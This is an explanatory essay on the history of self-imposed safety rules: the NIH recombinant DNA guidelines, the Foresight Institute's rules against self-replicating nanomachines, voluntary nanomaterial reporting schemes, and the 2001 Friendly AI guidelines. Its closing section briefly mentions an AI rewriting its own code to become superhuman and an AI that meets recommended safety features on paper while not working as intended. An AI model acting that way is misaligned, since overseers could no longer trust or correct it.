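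The most awkward rule for manufacturers was the 10-litre limit on harmful products, which the NIH had kept from the Asilomar statement. The NIH committee could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. Lilly began developing insulin before there were federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial work, and Irving Johnson describes the company's efforts to win acceptance for it. Lilly therefore had much to gain from the committee's goodwill. It may also have given up very little by complying, so its compliance is weaker evidence of restraint than Curtiss's decision to drop his own experiments in 1974.

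### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. An article in the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, warned of "dangers which the public knows little about" and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, helped start a controversy that consumed the city of Cambridge for months. Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up the cause, and the city council imposed a moratorium on some of the research. In February 1977, after a citizens' panel studied the question, the council replaced the moratorium with an ordinance that made the NIH rules compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones, and added some local requirements.

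Several other towns and states also passed rules. Cambridge's rules added less in practice than the uproar might suggest, because the council adopted most of the scientists' precautions. But they also applied to private companies in the city, which had not been covered before. The process gave residents who did not work in laboratories a say in the decision, as Capron and Science for the People had asked at the time of Asilomar.

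In early 1977, most people involved in the Washington debate thought a federal law was inevitable and argued only about its contents. Proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to a complete halt until the risks had been assessed. Four congressional committees held long hearings. One major bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

Cook-Deegan collects several explanations for this. The NIH committee was already at work, and the NIH later added non-biologists to it. Scientists increasingly agreed that accidents were unlikely to be serious, and they could point to the insulin work as a benefit. They also lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. Fredrickson, who wanted to keep the rules flexible, could tell scientists who disliked his committee that they would like Congress's version even less.

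The UCSF breach came during this debate. Ullrich destroyed his bacteria within days of a House hearing on the bills, and the NIH's deputy director knew about it. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the violation that spring might have led to a stricter and less flexible law. A prompt and open report might instead have reassured Congress that scientists owned up to their mistakes. Congress spent the spring and summer considering whether scientists could regulate themselves, but it did not know about the most relevant case.

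The failed bills probably increased compliance more than the ordinances did. They gave companies and universities a reason to follow the rules while a law seemed possible, much as the economic model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett would predict. It is therefore hard to say how well the rules would have worked without that threat.

### What the experiments found

Much of the original fear was that *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, could turn into a cause of epidemics, which would have made nearly every experiment suspect. Specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 to consider this, and Fredrickson credits the meeting with dismissing the idea that this was a serious hazard. K-12 was too feeble, and adding one or two genes was very unlikely to give it everything it would need to spread from person to person.

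Two discoveries about genes also strengthened the case for relaxing the rules. Biologists showed that bacteria can take up and join foreign DNA without human help, so some of the combinations made in laboratories were less novel than people had assumed. They also found that many animal genes contain interruptions that animal cells can edit out but bacteria cannot. A random piece of rat DNA was therefore unlikely to make *E. coli* produce a working rat protein.

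The most direct test addressed Robert Pollack's original fear about tumour viruses in gut bacteria. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents and infects mice very easily. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, their group put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and looked for signs of infection.

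The results, published in 1979, were reassuring. Mice given live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid did not become infected. Some constructions with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end could infect mice when injected, but far less effectively than the virus itself. Putting the viral DNA into bacteria had therefore made it much less dangerous to mice.

This was strong evidence about one kind of accident. It did not cover bacteria carrying the gene for a potent toxin, and results in mice may not apply to people. Rowe sat on the committee that wrote the rules, so he was not an outsider. But he chose a virus and an animal that gave infection a good chance of showing up, which a researcher who only wanted reassurance would have avoided.

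### How the rules came down

The committee started discussing revisions in May 1977, less than a year after the rules appeared, and the NIH published its first proposal that September. The revised version took effect in December 1978 and relaxed many requirements. Under it, later changes required at least 30 days' public notice, an open committee meeting and a final decision by the director. Fourteen new members joined the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

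About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so most later changes concerned that strain. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for some K-12 experiments and let many scientists notify only their local committee. It lowered the requirements again in November. In July 1981, after a letter from representatives of the local committees, the NIH exempted research with K-12 from the rules. The biologist looking for a rat gene, who had needed a P3 laboratory and specially weakened bacteria in 1976, could now generally do the experiment with ordinary K-12 and no NIH containment requirement.

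In April 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to run Asilomar. A working group under Susan Gottesman disagreed and drafted simpler rules that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH money. The committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and it took effect in April 1982.

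That June the committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, because it thought the 1972 international convention already covered this.

### Evidence or pressure?

*Self-Regulation of Science* by Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) presents the guidelines as four decades of successful self-regulation, made possible by scientists' openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. Grace likewise attributes the relaxations to new information. The design of the 1976 rules supports this reading. They deliberately started strict, required a review at least once a year, and allowed relaxation only on substantial relevant evidence. Falmouth and the polyoma experiment provided some of that evidence.

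The relaxations can also be read as self-interested. The people who judged the evidence were mostly biologists, and many of them wanted to get on with their work. By 1980 they had commercial reasons as well, since companies were racing to make insulin and the Supreme Court had ruled that June that inventors could patent engineered organisms. The NIH proposed its first relaxations well before Rowe and Martin published their results. The request that led to the K-12 exemption came from the committees that had to do the paperwork. Irving Johnson credits the changes to experience and to experts on infectious disease, but his company benefited from the looser rules.

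Pressure probably affected the speed of the changes more than their direction. The committee concentrated on K-12, the organism scientists knew most about. It kept closer control over experiments such as moving resistance to important drugs into new microbes, and it voted down a voluntary code sponsored by a Nobel laureate. If pressure had been the main cause, the committee would probably have loosened everything at about the same rate, including the rules with the least evidence behind them. The change of heart among scientists such as Baltimore fits either explanation, because people who work with an organism every day tend to fear it less, whether or not they should.

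Nobody can know how the system would have responded to bad news. Its revision procedure could tighten the rules as well as loosen them, but the main risk experiments all supported loosening them, so the guidelines were never tested in this respect. If Rowe's mice had fallen ill in 1978, the committee would have had to tell hundreds of laboratories, and several companies with investors, to stop.

### What remains in force

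Cline's experiments led the NIH committee to start reviewing proposals to put genes into patients. From 1984 a working group drew up more than a hundred questions for the scientists who made them, and by December 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposals. The NIH ended this review in 2019, leaving most of the work to the Food and Drug Administration and local boards.

The guidelines are still in force, under a longer title that includes synthetic DNA. Grace judged in 2015 that they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. But as amended in 2024, they still require institutions that receive NIH money for such research to have a biosafety committee, and institutions that break the rules can lose funding. Scientists need the NIH's approval to clone genes for the most potent toxins, or to give a microbe a drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally and that could make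 a disease harder to control. Copying rat DNA in the K-12 strain of E. coli is generally exempt, but a laboratory that wants to grow more than 10 litres of culture must ask its biosafety committee first.

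## What did the guidelines for molecular nanotechnology require?

Above all, the Foresight guidelines required that nobody build a machine that could copy itself in the wild. Most of the detailed rules describe ways to make such copying physically impossible. The rules were carefully engineered, although nobody knew how to build the machines they covered.

### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler described the assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A molecular tape, like punched paper tape, would direct the arm as it added atoms or small groups of atoms to an unfinished object. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the passage in which Drexler estimated how fast such a machine could copy itself.

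He expected a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, to contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would need 1,000 seconds to build a copy, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

A machine working alone and copying itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the total doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches more than 68 billion (2^36) in the same time. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. If they are mostly carbon, this takes about 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours.

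The replicators in this calculation float in a bottle of suitable chemicals, so they stop replicating when the chemicals run out. Drexler wrote that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions. The frightening case is a replicator that finds materials and energy outdoors and carries its own instructions. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas and Merkle, who helped write the guidelines, give such fears as the reason for them.

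### From Monterey to version 3.7

People around the Foresight Institute had discussed safety rules for more than a decade before twelve of them met in Monterey in February 1999. The twelve included Drexler, Peterson and Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research foundation, co-sponsored the workshop. Its chairman, Neil Jacobstein, led most of the later discussions.

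The group was slow to publish. Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. But according to Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the programme for a members' meeting, the drafters were still debating whether the text was ready for a wide audience when *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy in April 2000.

Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics shared a new danger because their products could copy themselves. Small groups might also be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years.

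Joy had reread Drexler's book and found some of its safeguards naive. Drexler had suggested an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He called instead for *relinquishment*, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that this would be hard to verify. Commercial laboratories would have to be inspected on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

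The institute invited Joy to its meeting in May. He made several suggestions, including an insurance requirement for developers, and Jacobstein worked the feedback into version 3.7, which the institute published in June. That version includes insurance incentives. The essay probably hastened publication, but it did not persuade the drafters to call for relinquishing any line of research.

### Cutting off the supplies

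The central rule is that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It limits what a machine can do, not just where people may use it. If a device escaped from a laboratory that followed the rule, it could not multiply. Brenner had the same idea at Asilomar when he promoted bacteria too weak to survive outdoors.

One way to meet the rule is to make the replicator depend completely on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. The vitamin might be a part that the machine needs but cannot make. An escaped replicator would have to stop once it used up its supply. A machine that could work, even badly, with a natural substitute would still be dangerous.

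Another way is to withhold the instructions. Drexler's 1986 replicator carried its instructions on a tape. In the *broadcast architecture*, a central computer sends instructions to many small constructors, perhaps as pressure waves, and each constructor carries out the current step without storing the plan. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. If the operator turns off the signal, the constructors can't continue.

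The broadcast design also has practical advantages. Constructors are smaller and simpler if they don't have to store and decode a plan, and an operator can quickly switch them to a new product. A company might therefore choose this design without any concern about gray goo, which would make it harder to attribute the choice to the guidelines.

The guidelines added several backup measures. Designers should route control signals through the whole device so that a piece that breaks off can't work on its own. They could also program in a termination date, after which the device would stop, but this is less dependable than a missing vitamin because the timer might fail. Replicating systems should also generate audit trails, or records of their activity, which might help investigators trace the source of a runaway replicator but wouldn't stop it.

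### A blueprint that breaks when it changes

All these safeguards could fail if replicators evolved. If a copying error produced a machine that no longer needed the vitamin, that machine would keep multiplying when the vitamin ran short and the others stopped, much as resistant bacteria survive an antibiotic.

The drafters therefore wanted any device that carries a full plan of itself to encrypt the plan so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". A small error in an unencrypted plan may produce a slightly different machine that still works and passes on the change. With suitable encryption, changing a single bit scrambles the whole decrypted plan, so a machine that inherited the error would have no usable instructions and would almost certainly fail.

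Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, explains the reasoning with Price's equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

A trait becomes more common to the extent that individuals with more of it leave more offspring, provided the offspring inherit it. If every working replicator is identical, the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring is zero and the population doesn't change, even if the machines compete fiercely for raw materials.

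The protection also depends on each new machine receiving a copy of the original encrypted file. If its parent instead decrypted the plan, used it and encrypted that working copy again, any error in the copy would pass to later generations in readable form.

A more serious weakness is that machines might inherit defects that aren't in the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology writer, that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Encrypting the blueprint would not help, because the blueprint would still be correct.

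Yudkowsky doubts that these defects would lead to much evolution. In his example, a replicator with an arm that lacks one carbon atom copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. Over the 66 doublings needed to make a ton, the faster line would gain less than one part in a million. He also expects replicators to run out of matter after relatively few generations, too soon for small advantages to add up.

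A reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that a disaster might not need much evolution. If replicators keep copying until a separate circuit stops them, one mutation that removes the circuit could start an exponential runaway. Encryption should prevent this if the mutation is in the blueprint. If the circuit breaks in one machine, that machine may go on building, but its copies will have working circuits and will stop. The dangerous case is a construction fault that disables a safeguard and recurs in every copy. Such a fault is unlikely to happen by accident, but nobody could test how unlikely without a real design.

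Freitas and Merkle describe other defences against copying errors. A machine could compute a checksum, a number derived from its plan, and build only if the number is correct. Engineers could also prefer brittle designs, in which almost any small change stops the machine from working.

None of this would stop someone who wanted a dangerous replicator and had the encryption key or the skill to design a replicator from scratch. According to the programme for the May meeting, technical fixes could effectively eliminate the problem of accidental gray goo, but weapons would require active countermeasures. The physicist Freeman Dyson had warned in 1972 that self-reproducing machines could bring ecological disaster. He particularly liked the encryption idea, but thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious".

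### Insurance, access and the law

The guidelines proposed incentives for compliance. Insurers could give discounts to developers who certified that they followed the guidelines. Developers who agreed to follow them would have access to advanced forms of the technology, while those who refused would, if possible, have a harder time getting patents, equipment and customers. Finished products would be available to everyone unless they threatened global security.

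These incentives depend on responsible developers developing the technology first, since they can't withhold it from a rival who already has it. Insurers would also have had trouble setting a discount because they had no accident records from which to estimate the risk.

For later versions, the drafters considered laboratory certificates, random inspections and stiff legal penalties, although they wanted the law to do no more than necessary. Their ideas got furthest with Congress in 2003. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, was one of the advisers on a nanotechnology bill, and the House passed a version calling for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The study would have covered self-replicating machines and encryption. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically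 feasible for manufacturing.

The drafters did not endorse any treaty. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it, and that law-abiding countries would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview quoted by the Foresight Institute, Merkle used the same figures against Joy's proposal. Joy's favourite precedent, the American renunciation of biological weapons and the 1972 convention against them, gives this argument some support, because the Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme.

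If one violator in ten thousand is enough to defeat a treaty, one is also enough to defeat voluntary guidelines, which weakens the argument. The drafters' position makes sense only if responsible countries could use their own nanotechnology to defend themselves against the violator. Joy thought such defences would be as dangerous as the weapons. If he was right, even an imperfect ban would help by reducing the number of laboratories at work. The guidelines suggest that moral repugnance may have reduced the use of biological weapons, so the drafters accepted that partial restraint can be worth something. They also conceded that both sides had reasonable arguments.

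### An incomplete precedent

The drafters cited the NIH Guidelines as a precedent, pointing out that privately funded researchers had continued to submit their plans for review when they didn't have to. In a January 2000 talk, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein called the NIH rules "remarkably successful" and said that researchers had learned from experience that they could be less conservative.

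This is mostly right as history, but it leaves out the pressure that grants and the threat of legislation had put on researchers and companies. The Foresight Institute had no grants to withhold, and no bill threatened to restrict work on assemblers.

The biologists also had organisms to test. The programme for the May 2000 meeting noted that biotechnology had "working replicators". The NIH could therefore set a numerical limit on the survival of weakened bacteria. The Foresight rules contain no such limit and no test that a design would have to pass, which would have been hard to write for a machine that had not been built.

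The drafters also claimed that the NIH rules "did achieve their intended effect". Nobody can know this, because the organisms came to look fairly harmless. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether similar rules would contain something dangerous. The drafters did, however, compare the difference between the two technologies to that between a 747 and a sparrow, and Freitas and Merkle call their principles only "crudely analogous" to the NIH's.

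James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, made a proposal closer to what had made the NIH rules effective. In the Foresight Institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he suggested that funding agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge to follow the guidelines before they paid for advanced work. The timing was good, because a year earlier the American Institute of Physics had reported that the president's science adviser had made nanotechnology one of eleven research priorities shared across government agencies. But a pledge about replicators would not have restricted most of the likely grantees, such as chemists working on new materials, because they had no plans to build one.

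### Who could have been bound in 2000?

Zyvex became the first company to support the guidelines. It employed two of the drafters, Merkle and Freitas, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the rules could persuade anyone else.

In 2000 Zyvex had a design for machines that build machines. A tiny robot arm would pick up ready-made parts and assemble a second arm on a facing surface. The two would then build two more, and so on until the surfaces were full. The arms could be tens or hundreds of microns across, more than a thousand times the length of Drexler's molecular arm. In 2001 the company won a five-year, $25 million federal award to develop small assemblers.

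Freitas and Merkle call this system "inherently safe" because its power, instructions and parts would all come from outside. The design follows the guidelines, but that doesn't show that the guidelines constrained Zyvex. An arm that needs factory-made parts laid out in exactly the right places couldn't function in the wild, so Zyvex would have had to do a lot of extra work to break the central rule.

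The guidelines did not cover companies that already worked with replicators in the form of engineered organisms. Freitas and Merkle mention that some of the leading ones had signed a bioethics statement, but consider it much less restrictive than the guidelines.

In terms of adoption, the guidelines had one sympathetic company, and nobody could build the technology. The drafters knew they were early. Jacobstein, citing an informal poll of researchers, expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive between 2010 and 2020. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, two of whom had been at Monterey, still put its most advanced stage decades away. The central rule was untested because nobody had built a machine to which it could apply.

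## What happened when nanotechnology arrived as new materials?

Nanotechnology reached the market as nanomaterials, ordinary materials made with structures under about 100 nanometres. They could not copy themselves, so Foresight's rules about replicators did not apply. The main worry was that tiny particles might be toxic. Most companies did not volunteer information about this when governments asked for it.

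### Sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers

By early 2004, some sunscreens, semiconductors and stain-resistant trousers contained simple forms of nanotechnology. Companies also sold carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders valued for their strength and electrical properties. A US law passed in late 2003 put federal spending on nanotechnology on course to exceed $1 billion a year by 2008. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued that politicians were really paying for Drexler's vision. One congressman spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

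Companies selling nanomaterials did not want to be associated with molecular manufacturing. An official of their trade body, the NanoBusiness Alliance, admitted to a reporter that it had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study of molecular manufacturing from the bill. The Alliance's president nevertheless mocked the idea of a "devious cabal" and described Drexler's supporters as "denizens of their mom's basements". The study was replaced with one of molecular self-assembly, which was much less useful to Drexler because molecules assemble themselves whenever water freezes, and manufacturers already relied on similar processes.

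### Fat fingers and frightened children

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, was the most prominent scientific critic of molecular manufacturing. He had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology research. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field.

In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would also be made of atoms, and would stick to the atoms they were meant to release. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about this.

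Drexler replied that assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. He said enzymes guide reactions without gripping every atom, and a machine could do the same by holding whole reactive molecules in position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water. An assembler that depended on water couldn't make steel or a silicon crystal, he said, and one that worked without it would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

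Drexler then described a factory that would fit on a desk, with conveyors and positioning devices in place of enzymes. The machinery would avoid most unwanted reactions by controlling which molecules met and at what angle. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction anyway. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

The main question was how long that list was, and neither man had the experiments to settle it. Drexler relied on theoretical analysis, mostly from his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley gave reasons to expect difficulty, but they did not come close to proving that no set of reactions would be enough.

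Smalley's last letter ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half of the student essays he read beforehand assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler had already suggested that Smalley was afraid of losing research funding. Smalley may have been, but that had no bearing on whether he was right about the chemistry.

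A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, then carried out the study Congress had ordered and chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well as self-assembly. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found that proponents of molecular manufacturing used accepted science but had not demonstrated many of their key ideas in experiments. It placed their work "outside the mainstream" of science and engineering, and said nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular factories might become.

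This was more favourable to Drexler than Smalley's verdict that assemblers were impossible. But the committee also advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, and Drexler's side had few. The quarrel probably made molecular manufacturing less respectable, but the lack of experiments would have been a serious obstacle even without the quarrel.

### Factories without replicators

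By the time of the committee's report, Drexler no longer thought manufacturers would want autonomous replicators. He and Chris Phoenix argued this in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". According to the abstract in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, productive machinery does not need to move around, use natural resources or gradually mutate.

The alternative was to divide the work among specialised machines fixed inside a factory. No machine would have all the tools and instructions needed to copy itself, and one taken out of the factory would stop working. The factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially, but only while people kept supplying materials and instructions.

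In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called runaway replicators "an obsolete distraction". He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo" and had described desktop factories sooner. He now worried mainly about what people might deliberately do with the technology, including in competition between countries.

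If Drexler and Phoenix's paper was right, the guidelines' central rule barred manufacturers from building something they had no reason to build, so following it would require almost no sacrifice. The remaining danger was that someone would deliberately build a weapon, which the guidelines could not prevent.

### Marks out of five

In 2004 Neil Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as scorecards, because companies and government agencies were already using self-assessment in their quality programmes. Professionals, companies and governments each had their own card, on which they scored themselves from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance) on every item. The maximum scores in this fourth version were 40 each for professionals and companies, and 55 for governments. The Foresight Institute said that precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage.

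The scores would have been hard to interpret. Four of the eight items for companies were about avoiding self-replicating machines or making them safe. A sunscreen manufacturer had no such machines, so it could give itself 20 points without changing anything. The item most relevant to its business was worth only five points and combined several demands, including controls suited to the particular material and rapid research on toxicity.

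Version 6 kept the scorecards and distinguished more clearly between the technologies. The Foresight Institute released it in April 2006, on the morning one of its associates spoke at a US Senate committee meeting on nanotechnology.

| | Version 3.7, June 2000 | Version 6, April 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Molecular nanotechnology | Passive nanomaterials, molecular factories and replicators |
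| Replication | Replicators must be unable to copy themselves in nature | Manufacturing should use safe designs that need no autonomous replicator |
| Particles | General regard for public health | Specific concern about inhalation, absorption through the skin and passage into the brain |
| Compliance | Principles and design rules | Principles and scorecards marked from 0 to 5 |

Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) defined an autonomous replicator as a device containing both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself, so a machine that received its instructions by broadcast would not count. Jacobstein accepted that skilled terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, turn safer systems into autonomous replicators. Dealing with them might require monitoring and an "immune" defence, an idea Bill Joy had criticised in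 2000.

Jacobstein expected industrial hygiene and extensions of existing regulations to deal with most of the risks of passive nanomaterials. This was sensible, but it meant that a nanotube company had little reason to consult Foresight instead of a workplace safety specialist.

The drafters had wanted organisations that sponsored nanotechnology research to adopt the guidelines. Version 6 also admitted, as version 3.7 had not, that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". Smalley's letters and the industry's lobbying help explain why. Researchers and companies whose money depended on public enthusiasm had good reason to avoid a document about machines that might destroy the biosphere.

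### Rules waiting for a technology

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and biotechnology executive whose comments had informed version 5, thought the emphasis was still wrong. Lewis (2009) reports that Rothblatt noticed the guidelines treated self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet nearly half of them dealt with it. Consistent with this, 12 of the 27 items in the 2004 scorecards mention self-replication.

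Rothblatt did not want to drop the subject, and proposed a treaty giving one international organisation exclusive rights to produce self-replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that a defence against malicious replicators would itself have to replicate, so a flat ban might remove the best protection against someone who broke it.

James Lewis, who maintained Foresight's website, went further and called the escaped assembler a "red herring". The biologists at Asilomar had a working technology and needed to show they could use it safely, but self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away. Lewis said that none of the work needed in the next decade or so depended on rules about escaped replicators.

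He was probably right about the work. The guidelines could still have been useful by preparing people for a later danger, but the drafters had to guess what the machines would look like, and Drexler himself changed the design within five years of the Monterey workshop. Lewis also suggested that other consequences might matter more, such as mass surveillance and the loss of most people's jobs, but rules for preventing replication in the wild would not address either of these.

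### Volunteering information about real materials

The materials already on sale led to a different set of voluntary measures. In 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published the Nano Risk Framework. It described how a company should follow a material from manufacture to disposal, assess the risks at each stage and record its decisions.

DuPont used the framework. EPA's *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists a 52-page risk assessment worksheet from DuPont for a light stabiliser. But a completed worksheet is weak evidence of restraint, because the company may have sold the product unchanged afterwards. Other companies could use the framework without joining anything, so there is no membership figure to compare with those of the government schemes.

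Governments ran the reporting schemes, so these were not strictly self-imposed guidelines, but they showed what companies would do when an agency asked for help and could not punish a refusal. Britain launched the first in September 2006, a two-year scheme to collect data on the physical properties and toxicity of nanomaterials. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quotes the minister, Lord Rooker, calling it "critical" that as many organisations as possible took part.

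Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted six submissions by April 2007. The department expected several more. Thirteen months later the total was nine, and the department was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies and researchers in the field. The scheme received eleven submissions in all, nine from industry and two from universities.

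The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its stewardship programme in January 2008. For the basic part, it asked companies for information they already had, and for the in-depth part, it asked them to help produce new test data. The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies or associations had submitted information on 123 materials by December. Four companies had agreed to the in-depth part, all for forms of carbon.

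The agency estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported by companies. This figure is rough because it came from comparing the submissions with two databases, one of which did not distinguish commercial materials from research samples. Some products in the databases were also outside the law that the programme supported. The submissions were more useful than the 90% figure suggests, since they covered 12 of the 14 materials an international testing programme had chosen as representative.

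The gaps in the content were more serious. Companies usually described what a material was and how they used it, but very few sent studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. The agency still said the programme could "be considered successful", but conceded that most companies seemed unwilling to test their materials voluntarily.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) was harsher. The group had written the framework with DuPont, so it was not hostile to voluntary measures in general. Its criticism is persuasive because the information on hazards and exposure that the agency had set out to collect was mostly missing.

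In February 2008 the European Commission added a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research, based on general principles such as precaution and accountability. A laboratory could agree with all of these principles without reporting any materials, so it is hard to say how many laboratories followed the code.

### From requests to requirements

The law already gave the EPA more power over some nanomaterials. Companies had to notify the agency before making or importing a new chemical, and in October 2008 it clarified that carbon nanotubes were chemically distinct from graphite. Between January 2005 and the interim report, the EPA reviewed more than fifty notices about new nanoscale chemicals. Where necessary, it limited their uses, restricted releases into the environment, and required gloves, respirators or new tests. These restrictions and requirements are much better evidence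 of constraint than anything in the voluntary programme.

The programme still helped the regulators by showing them what questions to ask and leading them to several companies that should have been filing notices about their nanotubes and fullerenes. The poor response also gave the EPA a reason to consider making companies report and test. Survey experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that even a shallow voluntary measure can weaken support for a law, but this one was so shallow that it strengthened the case for mandatory rules. That took years to have much effect. France required companies to declare their nanomaterials annually from 2013, and the EPA adopted a one-time reporting requirement in 2017.

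### Still no assembler

Molecular manufacturing remains a research goal. Researchers can move individual atoms, and in 2004 a group placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The National Research Council calculated that industry might work at the atomic scale in about 40 years if the smallest features on chips kept halving every five years, but warned that economics or physics could interrupt the trend. Zyvex Labs, a successor to the first company to support the guidelines, now sells equipment that patterns silicon by removing individual hydrogen atoms but cannot copy itself.

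As of 2025, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler, and the rule against replicators that could survive in the wild was still untested. The Foresight Institute still supports work on nanotechnology but also funds research on longevity, neurotechnology and AI safety.

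## What did the first AI safety guidelines expect AI to be like?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas shaped the guidelines, expected people to design an AI program by hand and give it explicit goals. The program would then rewrite its own code, and he thought it might become superhuman within hours. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are instead neural networks that a few rich companies train on enormous computers, which is closer to what an early critic predicted. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, so some of Yudkowsky's worries have become relevant again.

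### A counterpart to the Foresight Guidelines

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularity Institute published its Guidelines on Friendly AI on 14 June 2001 and the finished companion book the next day. "Friendly AI" meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes.

Yudkowsky was 21 when a draft of the book came out that April, and had not attended high school or college. He worried about AI but also advocated it. McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001) describes him as trying to hasten the "Singularity", a point at which progress becomes too fast for anyone to predict what follows. Yudkowsky hoped the institute's guidelines would become for AI what the Foresight Guidelines were for nanotechnology. Drexler, by then Foresight's chairman, supplied a favourable comment for the book.

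AI researchers were less impressed. One told McCullagh, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy of the University of Washington thought making a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. The institute had no code, and in an email that McCullagh circulated as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001), Yudkowsky complained that people were angry about this even though the institute was begging for money to start writing some. He also told McCullagh that if AI took another 50 years, there would be 50 years to plan for it.

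Unlike the Foresight drafters, Yudkowsky (2001) did not want his rules to become law. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he points out that an inspector could fairly easily check whether a replicator's blueprint was encrypted, as Foresight recommended, but an AI might have all the recommended features on paper and still not work as intended. He compared a law requiring friendliness to one requiring tidy, modular code, which would only make programmers who didn't understand the idea write code that looked modular.

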